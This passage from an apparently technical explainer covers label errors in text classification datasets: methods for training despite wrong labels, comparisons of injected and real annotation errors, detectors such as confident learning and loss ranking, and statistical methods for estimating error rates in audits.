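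The comparison with AG-News is not quite fair, because the Hausa training set has only 2,045 headlines of about ten words each, while AG-News items average 44 words. Zhu and colleagues did not inject random flips into the Hausa data, so part of the gap could come from the smaller dataset and shorter texts.

### Methods that compensate for noise

Many training methods are meant to resist wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues tried several on BERT, including noise matrices, co-teaching and label smoothing.

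A noise matrix uses the table of flip probabilities to convert the classifier's estimated probability of each true class into the probability of each label that an annotator might give. Training compares these converted probabilities with the actual label. The invented annotators from earlier label 30% of offensive comments harmless and 2% of harmless ones offensive. Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 0.9 probability of being offensive, and its label is "harmless". Without the matrix, the label has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3. With it, the label's probability is $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.37$ and the loss is 1.0. The comment then changes the classifier much less during training, because the matrix allows for the chance that the annotator missed an offensive comment. After training, the developer removes the matrix and uses the classifier's own estimate.

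Co-teaching trains two networks at the same time. Each one selects the texts with the lowest losses from a small batch, on the assumption that their labels are probably correct, and passes them to the other network, which learns only from those texts. If the developer believes that 30% of the labels are wrong, each network ends up discarding about 30% of the batch. The exchange is meant to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes.

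Ordinary training pushes the probability of the given label towards 1. Label smoothing lowers this target by taking a small share, for example 10%, and spreading it evenly over all classes. With four classes, the target becomes 0.925 for the given label and 0.025 for each of the others. Training then pushes the classifier less strongly towards extreme confidence in any label, including a wrong one.

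None of these methods improved much on plain BERT with early stopping. The largest gain on injected noise came from the noise matrix, which raised accuracy on AG-News from 88.9% to 92.9% with 45% of the labels flipped. On the rule-made noise, the largest gain was 1.2 points, on Yorùbá. Some methods lowered accuracy, and co-teaching reduced it from 47.0% to 31.7% on Hausa. The researchers gave the noise matrix and co-teaching the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate, so these two methods would probably do worse in practice.

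Modeling label errors helped older classifiers much more than it helped BERT. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (Jindal, Pressel and colleagues, 2019) added a matrix representing label errors to a convolutional network, a kind of classifier that detects short word patterns. The network learned the matrix during training, starting from the assumption of no errors. A penalty on large matrix entries kept the classifier from fitting all the noise itself and leaving the matrix unchanged. With 40% of the labels flipped, the method raised accuracy from 64.0% to 77.4% on film reviews, and from 68.4% to 83.1% on questions sorted into six types. When Zhu and colleagues attached the same kind of layer to BERT, the gain almost disappeared. On IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 85.9% with or without it. BERT's general training on language probably makes it more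 robust to wrong labels than the convolutional network.

### Telling wrong labels from right ones by their loss

Co-teaching works only if wrong labels have higher losses than right ones. To check this, Zhu and colleagues recorded the loss on every training label at early stopping. On AG-News with 70% random flips, the losses of right and wrong labels barely overlapped. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation. Here it was over 90%, even with plain training.

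Loss separated wrong labels from right ones much less well on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines. The keyword rules make the same mistake wherever the same words occur, so BERT can learn the mistake as a pattern. It then gives the wrong labels a higher probability, and their losses fall along with those of the right labels. The noise-handling methods did not improve the separation in any of these tests, which is consistent with their small effect on accuracy.

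Removing the high-loss labels before training did not work much better. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, divided the Hausa and Yorùbá training sets into parts, trained BERT on all but one part, and discarded texts in the remaining part whose loss exceeded a threshold, repeating this for every part. This removed correct labels along with wrong ones, and the noise fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. After retraining on the remaining texts, accuracy stayed at about 47% on Hausa and fell from 64.7% to 62.2% on Yorùbá.

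They had more success with a method that trains two classifiers on top of one BERT model and learns only from texts on which the two agree. It raised the score by 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá, but Hausa was still 33 points below its score with correct labels. They also reran co-teaching on Hausa and got 48.1%, compared with 31.7% in the earlier study. Because two implementations differed by 16.4 points on the same data, small gains for any one method deserve some caution.

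### Sellers' mistakes on a marketplace

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) provides the best controlled comparison of random and real errors. The researchers used 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from their employer, Allegro, a Polish online marketplace where sellers choose a category for each product. Sellers had put 74,094 of these products, or 15%, in the wrong category. The researchers know the right categories from customer complaints and from clean-up by Allegro's own experts. Most of the errors are plausible, such as a ceiling dome listed as a pendant lamp.

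One study trained the same classifier on the same titles with a correct set of labels and with other sets in which 15% of the labels were wrong. This avoids the weakness in the comparison between AG-News and Hausa. The study also tested nine methods for learning from noisy labels.

| Training labels | Plain training | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Any wrong category, at random | 72.0% | 73.3% |
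| Each category flipped to one arbitrary other | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Flips between neighbouring categories | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| Flips between categories the classifier confuses | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Sellers' real mistakes | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Random flips lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while the sellers' mistakes lowered it by 11. With 40% random noise, accuracy was 67.3%, still higher than with the sellers' 15%. Flips between easily confused categories most closely imitated the real errors but lowered accuracy by only 4 points. These flips assign plausible wrong categories to random titles within a category, whereas a seller's mistake also depends on the product.

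The researchers measured how often the classifier's prediction for a mislabelled validation title matched the wrong label. The classifier had not trained on these titles, so it could not have memorised their labels. The share was close to zero for random flips, 2% to 8% for the harder kinds of injected noise, and as much as 70% for the sellers' mistakes. The classifier had learned how sellers go wrong and applied this to new products. Sellers had also misfiled about 15% of the test titles. If the classifier repeated 70% of those mistakes, it would get 10.5% of the test set wrong. That is close to the whole loss of accuracy, although the classifier would have missed some of those titles anyway.

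The errors also cluster in a minority of categories. Over half of the products (56%) are in categories where fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, and 11% are in categories where more than 40% are. Sellers often list safety shoes as derby shoes or ankle boots, and all-season tyres as summer tyres. A classifier may see many safety shoes with the wrong label and few with the right one, and according to the theory, more data will not help in that case.

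The nine methods helped with injected noise. At 40% noise, when the mislabelled titles in each category all received the label of one other category, early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 66.1%. This method penalises the classifier for moving away from its own earlier predictions, which it is thought to make before it starts to memorise wrong labels. On the sellers' mistakes, no method gained more than 0.02 points, and some lowered accuracy considerably. A method that skips the 15% of titles with the highest losses got 59.1%. The researchers suspect that such methods discard correct examples from small categories, which have few examples to begin with.

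Some features of the dataset limit how far these figures apply to marketplaces in general. The researchers set the share of wrongly labelled products at about 15%, so it is not an estimate of how often sellers err. They chose the correctly labelled products from the most popular items, because staff check those carefully. Popular products may also have clearer or more typical titles than the misfiled ones, which could make the errors easier for a classifier to learn as a pattern. Machine translation of the titles from Polish to English lowered accuracy by about 3 points, but the gap between correct and real labels was nearly the same in both languages, at 11.4 points in Polish and 11.1 in English.

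They also scored the classifier after ten epochs without early stopping, so some of the loss might have been avoidable. But a study of a related task suggests early stopping would not have recovered much of it.

### Real errors in entity recognition

Named entity recognition labels the names of people, places and organisations in a text, whereas text classification labels the whole text. For *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) collected six sets of flawed entity labels for the same 5,885 sentences of English news. The labels came from experts, crowd workers (combined in two ways), matching against knowledge bases, hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-3.5. For each set, they also made an artificial copy by flipping labels at random with the same confusion rates between classes.

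Models trained on real errors had an average F1 of 74.4, compared with 76.9 for models trained on artificial errors. The experts' errors affected only 5.5% of the entities but reduced F1 from 94.0 to 89.8, while an artificial copy of those errors reduced it only to 93.7. The exception was the labels from hand-written rules, where the artificial errors lowered F1 more than the real ones.

They then trained for 100 epochs and tracked how well the model fitted the flawed and the correct labels. With artificial errors, it matched the correct labels better at first and memorised the flawed ones later, as BERT had done with random flips. With real errors, it matched the flawed labels better from the start. Using the correct test labels to choose when to stop training, which no developer could do, improved the average F1 over the six sets by less than a point.

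The researchers knew which sentences had wrong labels, so they could train only on the correct ones. This raised the average from 74.4 to 84.7, even though it meant discarding a large part of the data in the noisier sets. The best of the six noise-handling methods they tried achieved only a small part of this gain, with an average of 76.0.

### Plausible errors that do little extra harm

Some realistic kinds of noise do less damage. For *NoisywikiHow*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected 89,143 instructions from the how-to website wikiHow, such as "Check calories on food packaging", each labelled with one of 158 categories, such as "Losing Weight". To imitate human error, they replaced the instructions in a chosen share of the training examples with very similar ones from other categories, but kept the original labels. They started with the examples that had the closest lookalikes, since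 annotators tend to make mistakes on hard cases.

With 40% realistic noise, a fine-tuned model reached 54.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% with 40% random flips and 61.7% with correct labels. At 10%, realistic noise was slightly less harmful than random flips. When the researchers continued training for 20 epochs, accuracy fell much less with realistic noise than with random flips, and they concluded that models generalise better from realistic noise.

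This conflicts with the Allegro results, possibly because of how the noise was built. The substitute instructions came from outside the cleaned dataset and could belong to categories that the classifier never had to predict. A sentence from a missing category blurs the boundaries of the label it carries, but it does not teach the classifier to put one tested category's texts in another, as sellers do with tyres. The flatter curve does agree with the Hausa result, where training to the end was no worse than stopping early. Wrong labels that follow a pattern do their harm early in training, so memorisation adds less harm later.

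As with BERT, the losses of right and wrong labels separated well under random flips and overlapped heavily under the realistic noise. Accordingly, co-teaching gained 1.3 points with 40% random flips and nothing with 40% realistic noise. One method helped with both, by 2.8 points on the realistic noise and 3.3 on the random. It averages the classifier's predictions over the course of training, uses the averages as soft labels, and retrains on them several times, which takes a lot of compute.

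### Fine-tuning experiments from 2026

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, extended the random-flip experiment to models that generate text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to write whether a Yelp review was positive or negative. They flipped labels in some runs, and in others they kept the labels but added typing or grammar errors to the reviews.

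| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typing and grammar errors made almost no difference. Wrong labels reduced performance slightly at 20% and a lot at 40%, the kind of steep increase in harm that the two-class theory predicts. The differences between the models are harder to interpret. Qwen2 is larger than GPT-2 but did much worse, and Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so chance variation between runs must be considerable.

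Li and Sen trained all of GPT-2's parameters but only small added components in the other two models, a less resource-intensive technique called LoRA. They cite earlier experiments in which such techniques resisted label noise better, perhaps because a small component has less room to memorise. They did not find this in their own check. With 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 reached 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full training. All three models are old or small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the largest current models would behave.

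Developers now often use a language model to write the labels, and sometimes the texts too. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied how many such examples a classifier needs and how many errors it tolerates. Their classifier, Laya, reads a message and a question, such as which department should handle the message, and picks one of the listed answers. A language model wrote messages to fit each answer. It then answered each question again without access to the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the examples where the two answers matched, which left 2,818 for training. They tested Laya on 1,065 others from the same source.

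Laya scored 69.4% before fine-tuning, 74.3% after training on 143 examples, 84.8% on 1,413 and 86.9% on the full set. With the full set, random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, although a drop of up to 1.7 points remains possible. Random errors lowered the score by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. The researchers also introduced systematic errors by replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that well-trained versions of Laya most often confused with the right one. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, over twice as much as random errors at the same rate. With twelve possible topics, random errors at 20% move less than 2% of a topic's examples to each wrong topic, while the systematic errors move all 20% to the single most similar topic.

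They converted these losses into equivalent numbers of correct examples. The 2,818 examples with 20% random errors were equivalent to about 1,100 correct ones, and 1,413 such examples were equivalent to about 480. The noise multiplied the number of examples needed by 2.6 and 2.9 respectively, close to the 2.8 that theory predicts for two classes. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since many of these questions have more than two answers. With systematic errors, the 2,818 examples were equivalent to only about 455 correct ones, a factor of 6.

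Noise also lowered Laya's confidence, as the theory predicts. With correct labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. With 40% of the labels randomly wrong, it was 24 points lower. Some of this drop may have occurred because the researchers had adjusted Laya's confidence using examples with the same proportion of wrong labels.

To estimate how many errors a language model's labels contain, Khan and Misri had a second model from another family label the test examples. The two models disagreed on 3.5% of the examples. Khan and Misri calculate that wrong labels at that rate would lower a classifier's score by 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. In about half of the disagreements over a choice of answers, the second model picked the commonly confused answer, so the real errors are probably somewhere between random and systematic.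 The comparison cannot detect cases where both models make the same mistake.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and the test examples have the same artificial style as the training examples. Khan and Misri stress that their results are not evidence about human labels. They also cite a more encouraging study of noise-handling methods, in which Ye and colleagues revised a language model's labels using the labels of similar texts and improved a BERT classifier by about 7 points on average.

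### Texts without one trusted label

These experiments all need correct labels, at least in the test set. They therefore usually use tasks where the answer is largely settled, such as identifying the topic of a news item, the category of a product or whether a review is favourable.

Agro and Aldarmaki used datasets in which several people had labelled the same items, and created noise by replacing some reference labels with the answers of annotators who had disagreed. In a dataset of tweets labelled with each word's part of speech, 10% noise reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.0% to 82.1%. In another, where annotators had judged pairs of sentences as in the Weber-Genzel study, 30% noise reduced accuracy only from 85.0% to 82.0%. Noise-handling methods improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point on either dataset.

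The small drop on the sentence pairs might mean that BERT copes well with human disagreement, or that many of the substituted labels were not wrong. In one pair, a man is having his picture taken while four onlookers watch, and the second sentence says that the people are ignoring him. The reference label is "contradiction" and the substitute is "no relationship". The onlookers are watching something, but the first sentence does not say it is the man, so both labels are defensible. Agro and Aldarmaki acknowledge that they cannot tell errors from ambiguity here, and that the supposedly clean test set may contain the same ambiguity.

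This problem affects a much larger share of texts in hate speech and toxicity data. BERT's tolerance of 40% random label errors on news topics is therefore weak evidence about how label errors affect a classifier for offensive comments, where annotators' disagreements depend on the wording and the reference label may be only one of several readings. A researcher who wanted to run the experiment on the tweet about setting fire to Fox News would first have to decide which of its two labels was wrong.

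## How audits find and count label errors

In most of the experiments above, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had introduced the errors themselves. Someone who audits an existing dataset has only the texts and their labels, and can usually recheck only a small part of them. An audit can find wrong labels so that someone can correct them, or estimate how many there are so that readers know how far to trust a score.

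Counting label errors and finding them require different kinds of samples. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts, 300 of them mislabelled, and an auditor can check 500. A random 500 would contain about 15 mislabelled texts, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate but leaves about 285 errors in place. If the auditor instead checked the 500 texts that a program ranked as most suspicious, and half were mislabelled, the audit would find 250 errors. However, that 50% rate could not be used to estimate the error rate in the other 9,500 texts.

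### Confident learning

Confident learning, a widely used method, compares a classifier's probabilities with the given labels to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled it from earlier ideas and released it as free software. The ten film reviews below and their probabilities are invented.

| No. | Review | Given label | Probability of "positive" |
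|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warm, funny film with a superb cast | positive | 0.95 |
| 2 | Beautiful from first shot to last | positive | 0.92 |
| 3 | I would happily watch it again | positive | 0.90 |
| 4 | Slow to start, but worth the wait | positive | 0.63 |
| 5 | Two hours I will never get back | positive | 0.10 |
| 6 | Dull, badly acted and far too long | negative | 0.05 |
| 7 | The jokes fall flat | negative | 0.10 |
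| 8 | Passable if you have nothing else to do | negative | 0.50 |
| 9 | A delight, and my children loved it | negative | 0.95 |
| 10 | Oh wonderful, another brilliant sequel nobody wanted | negative | 0.80 |

Reviews 5 and 9 have the wrong label. Review 10 is labeled correctly, but it is sarcastic and the classifier's prediction follows the literal meaning of the words.

The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a classifier that has not trained on the review in question. A classifier trained on review 5 might have memorised its wrong label and given "positive" a high probability. Auditors usually avoid this with cross-validation, as Agro and Aldarmaki did on the Hausa headlines. The auditor trains a classifier on all but one part of the dataset, gets probabilities for that part, and repeats this for every part. When Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation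 Error Detection*, skipped cross-validation on film reviews from IMDb, the share of known errors that confident learning found fell by 63 percentage points.

Next, each class gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the reviews that carry its label. For "positive" this is the mean of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.63 and 0.10, or 0.70. For "negative" it is the mean of one minus the probabilities in the table, or 0.52. A single cut-off of 0.5 would work badly when a classifier is more confident about one class than another, as often happens when that class is much more common. In the Amazon product reviews that Northcutt and colleagues studied, 79% had five stars and only 9% had one.

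The method then counts each review as likely positive if its probability of "positive" is at least 0.70, and as likely negative if its probability of "negative" is at least 0.52. If a text passes more than one threshold, it goes to the class with the highest probability. Reviews 4 and 8 pass neither and drop out of the count, as a text that fitted none of the categories probably would. The other eight give this table:

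| Given label | Likely positive | Likely negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | 2 | 2 |

The off-diagonal cells, where the given and likely labels differ, contain the suspected errors. To estimate their share of the whole dataset, the method scales each row up to the number of reviews with that label. Each label has five reviews, so the first row becomes 3.75 and 1.25, and the second becomes 2.5 and 2.5. The off-diagonal total is 3.75 out of 10, an estimated error rate of 37.5%, compared with a true rate of 20%. Much of the excess comes from the sarcastic review. If the classifier had given it a 0.20 probability of being positive, the estimate would have been 25%.

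Finally, the audit ranks the suspected errors by margin, lowest first. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. It is −0.90 for review 9, −0.80 for review 5 and −0.60 for review 10, so an auditor with time to read only two reviews would find both errors without reading review 10, the false alarm.

The method makes the same kind of mistake on real data. Among the Amazon reviews, it correctly flagged as mislabeled a five-star review that told readers not to waste their money. But it also mistook the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" for a five-star one. The classifier averaged the meanings of words and short phrases, so it was unlikely to detect sarcasm.

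Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-dependent, the correct label is the most common one for every class, and the classifier's probabilities are not too far off. They tested it on a set of images with class-dependent errors injected into 20% of the labels. It found 86% of the wrong labels, but 33% of the labels it flagged were correct, even though its main assumption held. This is a good reason to have a person check flagged labels before changing them.

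### Ranking by loss

A better classifier can improve the list of suspected errors more than a better rule for interpreting the classifier's probabilities. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) sorts texts by their loss on the given label, without thresholds or a table of counts. In the invented example, the losses are 3.0 for review 9, 2.3 for review 5 and 1.6 for review 10, the same order as before. With two classes, margin and loss always give the same order, because both depend only on the probability of the given label.

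The model supplying the probabilities was different. The earlier work on IMDb used fastText, a simple classifier that averages word representations. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, and their best version averaged the probabilities of three such models.

Confident learning had flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDb test set. Chong and colleagues instead flagged the 1,310 reviews with the highest loss and had five crowd workers judge each one. They counted a flag as correct if fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label. They did the same with 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews.

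| Method | IMDb: correct flags out of 1,310 | Amazon: correct flags out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning with fastText | 541 (41%) | 505 (51%) |
| Loss, average of three language models | 909 (69%) | 660 (66%) |

Flags at the top of the list were more accurate than the rest. Of the 316 IMDb reviews with the highest loss, 87% were correctly flagged. Applying confident learning to the language models' probabilities selected almost the same 316 reviews, and on Amazon it did slightly worse than loss alone.

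Some of the flags counted as correct may not be label errors. For 581 of the 909 on IMDb, no label had a majority among the five workers, who could also choose "neutral" or "off-topic". Many of those reviews may be mixed, in which case the original label was one defensible reading. Most workers agreed on a replacement label for only the other 328. Counting only those, the precision was 25%, against 14% for confident learning.

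### What detectors miss

Klie and colleagues compared 18 error detectors on nine English datasets. They used average precision to score the detectors that rank items by how likely their labels are to be wrong. To calculate it, one goes down the list, notes the share of wrong labels so far each time a wrong label appears, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the dataset's error rate.

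As in the training experiments, random errors were easier to detect than human ones. Ranking by the probability of the given label, which is equivalent to ranking by loss, scored 0.87 on a set of travel enquiries with 5% of the labels altered at random. It scored 0.28 on IMDb, where 2% of the labels were real errors. The IMDb score is probably too low, because the list of known errors came from confident learning's flags and detectors lost points for finding genuine errors outside that list.

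Simple detectors did well. One of the best methods overall trains a classifier by cross-validation and flags every text whose predicted label differs from the given one. Its combined F1 over the nine datasets was 0.49, compared with 0.39 for confident learning.

Klie and colleagues examined 293 known errors in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles for named entity recognition, to see which errors detectors miss. Some were plain mistakes, such as labelling Iberia an organisation in a sentence about a visit to the peninsula. Others were inconsistencies, such as labelling sports teams as places in some sentences and as organisations in others. Inconsistencies made up about half of the 50 easiest errors, which at least half of the 16 detectors found, and about three quarters of the 165 hardest. The detector that compares a classifier's answer with the label found none of the hard inconsistencies,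 and the best detector found 14% of them.

A classifier flags a label only if it is unusual for that sort of text, so it misses inconsistencies where half of the annotation teams label one way and half the other. Detectors that search for the same words with different labels found 63% of medium-difficulty inconsistencies, compared with 31% for classifiers. But these detectors depend on repeated wording, and whole comments or reviews seldom repeat.

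Systematic errors are worse still, because a detector trained on the labels under audit learns those errors as correct. In the earlier example, annotators mark 60% of harmless comments containing a certain dialect word as toxic, so 60 of every 100 such labels are wrong. A well-trained classifier gives each of these comments a 0.6 probability of being toxic, which means the wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and the right ones 0.92. The auditor's list, sorted by loss, therefore puts the 40 correct labels above the 60 errors. If the auditor accepted the classifier's suggestions without reading the comments, all 100 would end up marked as toxic. Cross-validation does not help, because the same annotators labelled every part of the dataset.

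Chong and colleagues studied tweets in which both experts and crowd workers had labelled each word's part of speech. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' on 20% of the words. Models trained on the crowd's labels agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of the test words but with the experts on only 82.0%. When the researchers used their loss ranking to correct the test labels, the measured score was 88.5%, still 6.5 points too high. The ranking found 48% of the crowd's errors when they checked as many words as there were errors. It found 66% in a version where most of the errors came from individual workers who had disagreed with the final label, even though errors in that version were only a quarter as common and so should have been harder to find.

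One way around the problem is to use a detector that never trains on the labels under audit. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a set of prompted language models this way to flag suspicious items. But language models may have picked up the annotators' misreading from the human writing they were trained on. A safer check is to have a person read a random sample of the comments with the instructions at hand, provided that this person does not share the misreading.

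### Estimating the error rate

If an auditor checks only flagged texts, the number of confirmed errors divided by the size of the dataset is a lower bound on the error rate. The bound depends heavily on the detector. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers check the same number of IMDb test labels for each detector, with the same instructions. The errors the workers confirmed gave a lower bound of 2.2% for confident learning and 3.6% for the loss ranking.

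To get the full rate, the auditor also has to check some texts that the detector did not flag. If the detector flags a share $f$ of the texts, and the error rates are $e_1$ among flagged and $e_2$ among unflagged texts, the overall rate is

$$e = f e_1 + (1-f) e_2.$$

An audit that checks only flagged texts counts the errors among them and treats the unflagged texts as error-free. Errors among unflagged texts can easily outnumber those among flagged texts, because most texts are unflagged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that the estimated error rate in the image collection ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20% when experts checked a sample of unflagged pictures.

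The simplest unbiased estimate comes from a random sample in which somebody checks every item. Suppose 34 labels in a random sample of 160 are wrong. The estimated rate is $\hat{e} = 34/160 = 21.3\%$, and the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{e} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n}} = 21.3\% \pm 6.3\%,$$

or about 15% to 28%. If many auditors each drew their own sample and calculated an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

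The figures come from Nahum and colleagues' audit of BEGIN, a dataset whose labels record whether a chatbot's reply is consistent with a source text. They used a more exact formula, which adjusts for the sample being a sizeable part of the dataset, and got a lower limit of 15.8%. Their sample was random, but they had experts check only the 55 or so items on which the language models disagreed with the label, and assumed that the other labels were right. The 34 errors they counted therefore exclude any that the models shared with the annotators, so even 21.3% is closer to a minimum than an unbiased estimate.

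The interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so halving its width takes four times as many checks. For a dataset with 3% wrong labels, getting within two points of the true rate takes about 280 checks, and getting within one takes about 1,120. Even if 160 checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. Auditors with enough time can check every label instead of sampling. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a benchmark and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong.

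A random sample is least useful when the class of interest is rare. Suppose 300 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, and annotators missed 100 of those 300. A random check of 1,000 tweets would contain about one of these errors, so the auditor would report an error rate near 0.1%, even though annotators missed a third of the hateful tweets. It makes sense to sample each label separately and to concentrate on the errors that would change the result most.

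### Sequential audits

The interval above assumes that the auditor decided on 160 checks in advance. In practice, people are tempted to look at the results as they go and stop once the interval seems narrow enough. Every extra look adds a chance of stopping on an interval that misses the true rate, so this can happen much more than 5% of the time. ATLAS, a method from October 2026, gives intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) also use it to choose which labels to check next in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*.

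The intervals rest on an imaginary bet. To test a candidate error rate, say 10%, the auditor imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the true rate is lower. Each time a randomly chosen label is right, the gambler's money grows by a tenth, and each time one is wrong, the gambler loses nine tenths of it. If the true rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because $0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a one in 40 chance of ever turning one dollar into 40, so the auditor rules out 10% if the money reaches 40 dollars. With these stakes, that happens after 39 labels if all of them are correct.

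A second gambler bets that the rate is higher than 10%, and other pairs do the same for every other candidate value. The values that no gambler has ruled out form the interval. Each of the two gamblers betting against the true rate has at most a one in 40 chance of reaching 40 dollars, so the chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

To choose what to check, ATLAS groups the texts by their given label, and sometimes also by source. It uses the checks so far to predict how often each group's labels are wrong. Then it picks more often from groups that are large and whose corrections would have an uncertain effect on the score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are labelled offensive and the rest harmless, and ATLAS predicts that 20% of the "offensive" labels and 2% of the "harmless" labels are wrong. The predicted overall error rate is then 3.8%. With the settings Lin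 and colleagues used, about one check in five would go to a comment labelled offensive, twice that group's share of the dataset.

Such uneven sampling would exaggerate the error rate if the auditor simply counted the errors. Each check therefore corrects the prediction by a weighted amount:

$$Z = \hat{\theta} + \frac{M}{N\pi}\,(d - \hat{d}).$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the prediction for the whole dataset, $N$ is the number of texts, $M$ is the number still unchecked in the chosen group, $\pi$ is the chance of choosing that group, $d$ is the checked text's contribution to the score, and $\hat{d}$ is the prediction of that contribution. In the example, a wrong "offensive" label has a weight of $M/(N\pi) = 100/(1000 \times 0.2) = 0.5$, half its weight in an ordinary random sample, because the auditor was twice as likely to pick it. The bets use $Z$ in place of the simple right-or-wrong result.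 Poor predictions only make the audit longer, since $Z$ is still right on average.

The contribution $d$ represents a label's effect on the metric. For a plain error rate, $d$ is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one, but an auditor can use other values for other scores. Lin and colleagues developed the method for conservation schemes that pay landowners according to the variety of wildlife that cameras record. Mistaking a cow for a lion can add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species may barely change the score. In their Kenyan data, correcting the labels lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94.

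The method was tested by replaying audits of datasets whose corrected labels were already known. One is CleanCoNLL, which contains the CoNLL-2003 news articles with corrected labels. The table gives the median number of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, with 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Kenyan wildlife records | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 281 |
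| ATLAS intervals with random sampling | 814 | 293 |
| An earlier sequential method | 4,021 | 435 |
| Fixed sample size, no assumptions about the data | 4,154 | 4,670 |

On the news articles, choosing what to check saved only 12 checks. Lin and colleagues expect little gain when the groups are similar. Another sequential method had a lower median there, at 233, but about a quarter of its runs did not reach the target within 5,000 checks. The target, an interval of two points either way, is also loose for this dataset, because the 119 checks that the ordinary formula requires imply that only about 1% of the labels are wrong. Choosing what to check helped more with complicated scores. For five of them, including F1 on CleanCoNLL, it took 36% to 71% fewer checks than random sampling with the same type of interval.

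All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from checking part of a dataset, and are calculated as if the checker's verdicts were correct. Checkers' mistakes can be a bigger source of error than the sampling. Chong and colleagues repeated the crowd check of the 1,310 IMDb flags from the 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues. They suspected that some of the original workers had barely read the reviews, so they added a qualification test and planted questions with known answers. The number of confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541, and agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Experts then judged 100 of the IMDb and Amazon reviews without knowing the earlier verdicts. They agreed with the original workers on 52 and with the screened workers on 72.

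## What audits of text datasets have found

Published label error rates for text datasets range from about 1% to 50%. The highest rate came from a sample of sentences that classifiers often got wrong. The rates vary partly because some datasets are worse than others, and partly because the auditors differed in which texts they checked, who did the checking and what they counted as an error. Many of the errors they counted have no agreed correction.

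### Ten benchmark test sets

Northcutt and colleagues carried out the first broad audit in 2021, on ten heavily cited test sets: six of images, three of text and one of audio. Confident learning flagged suspicious labels, and five workers on Mechanical Turk judged each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. A worker saw the given label and the one the classifier preferred, and could choose either, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. The text datasets gave these results:

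| | 20 Newsgroups | IMDb | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 7,532 | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged | 93 | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked | 93 | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Counted as errors | 82 | 725 | 732 |
| Estimated error rate | 1.09% | 2.90% | 3.90% |
| Errors with no majority answer | 43 | 552 | 430 |
| Errors with an agreed correction | 22 | 173 | 302 |

Of the 725 errors in IMDb, only 173 had a different label that most workers agreed on. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, so most of the "errors" are disagreements. Counting only agreed corrections lowers the error rate to 0.7% for IMDb, about 1.6% for Amazon and 0.3% for 20 Newsgroups. Workers reached no majority on two thirds of the errors across the three text datasets, compared with about a quarter across the six image datasets.

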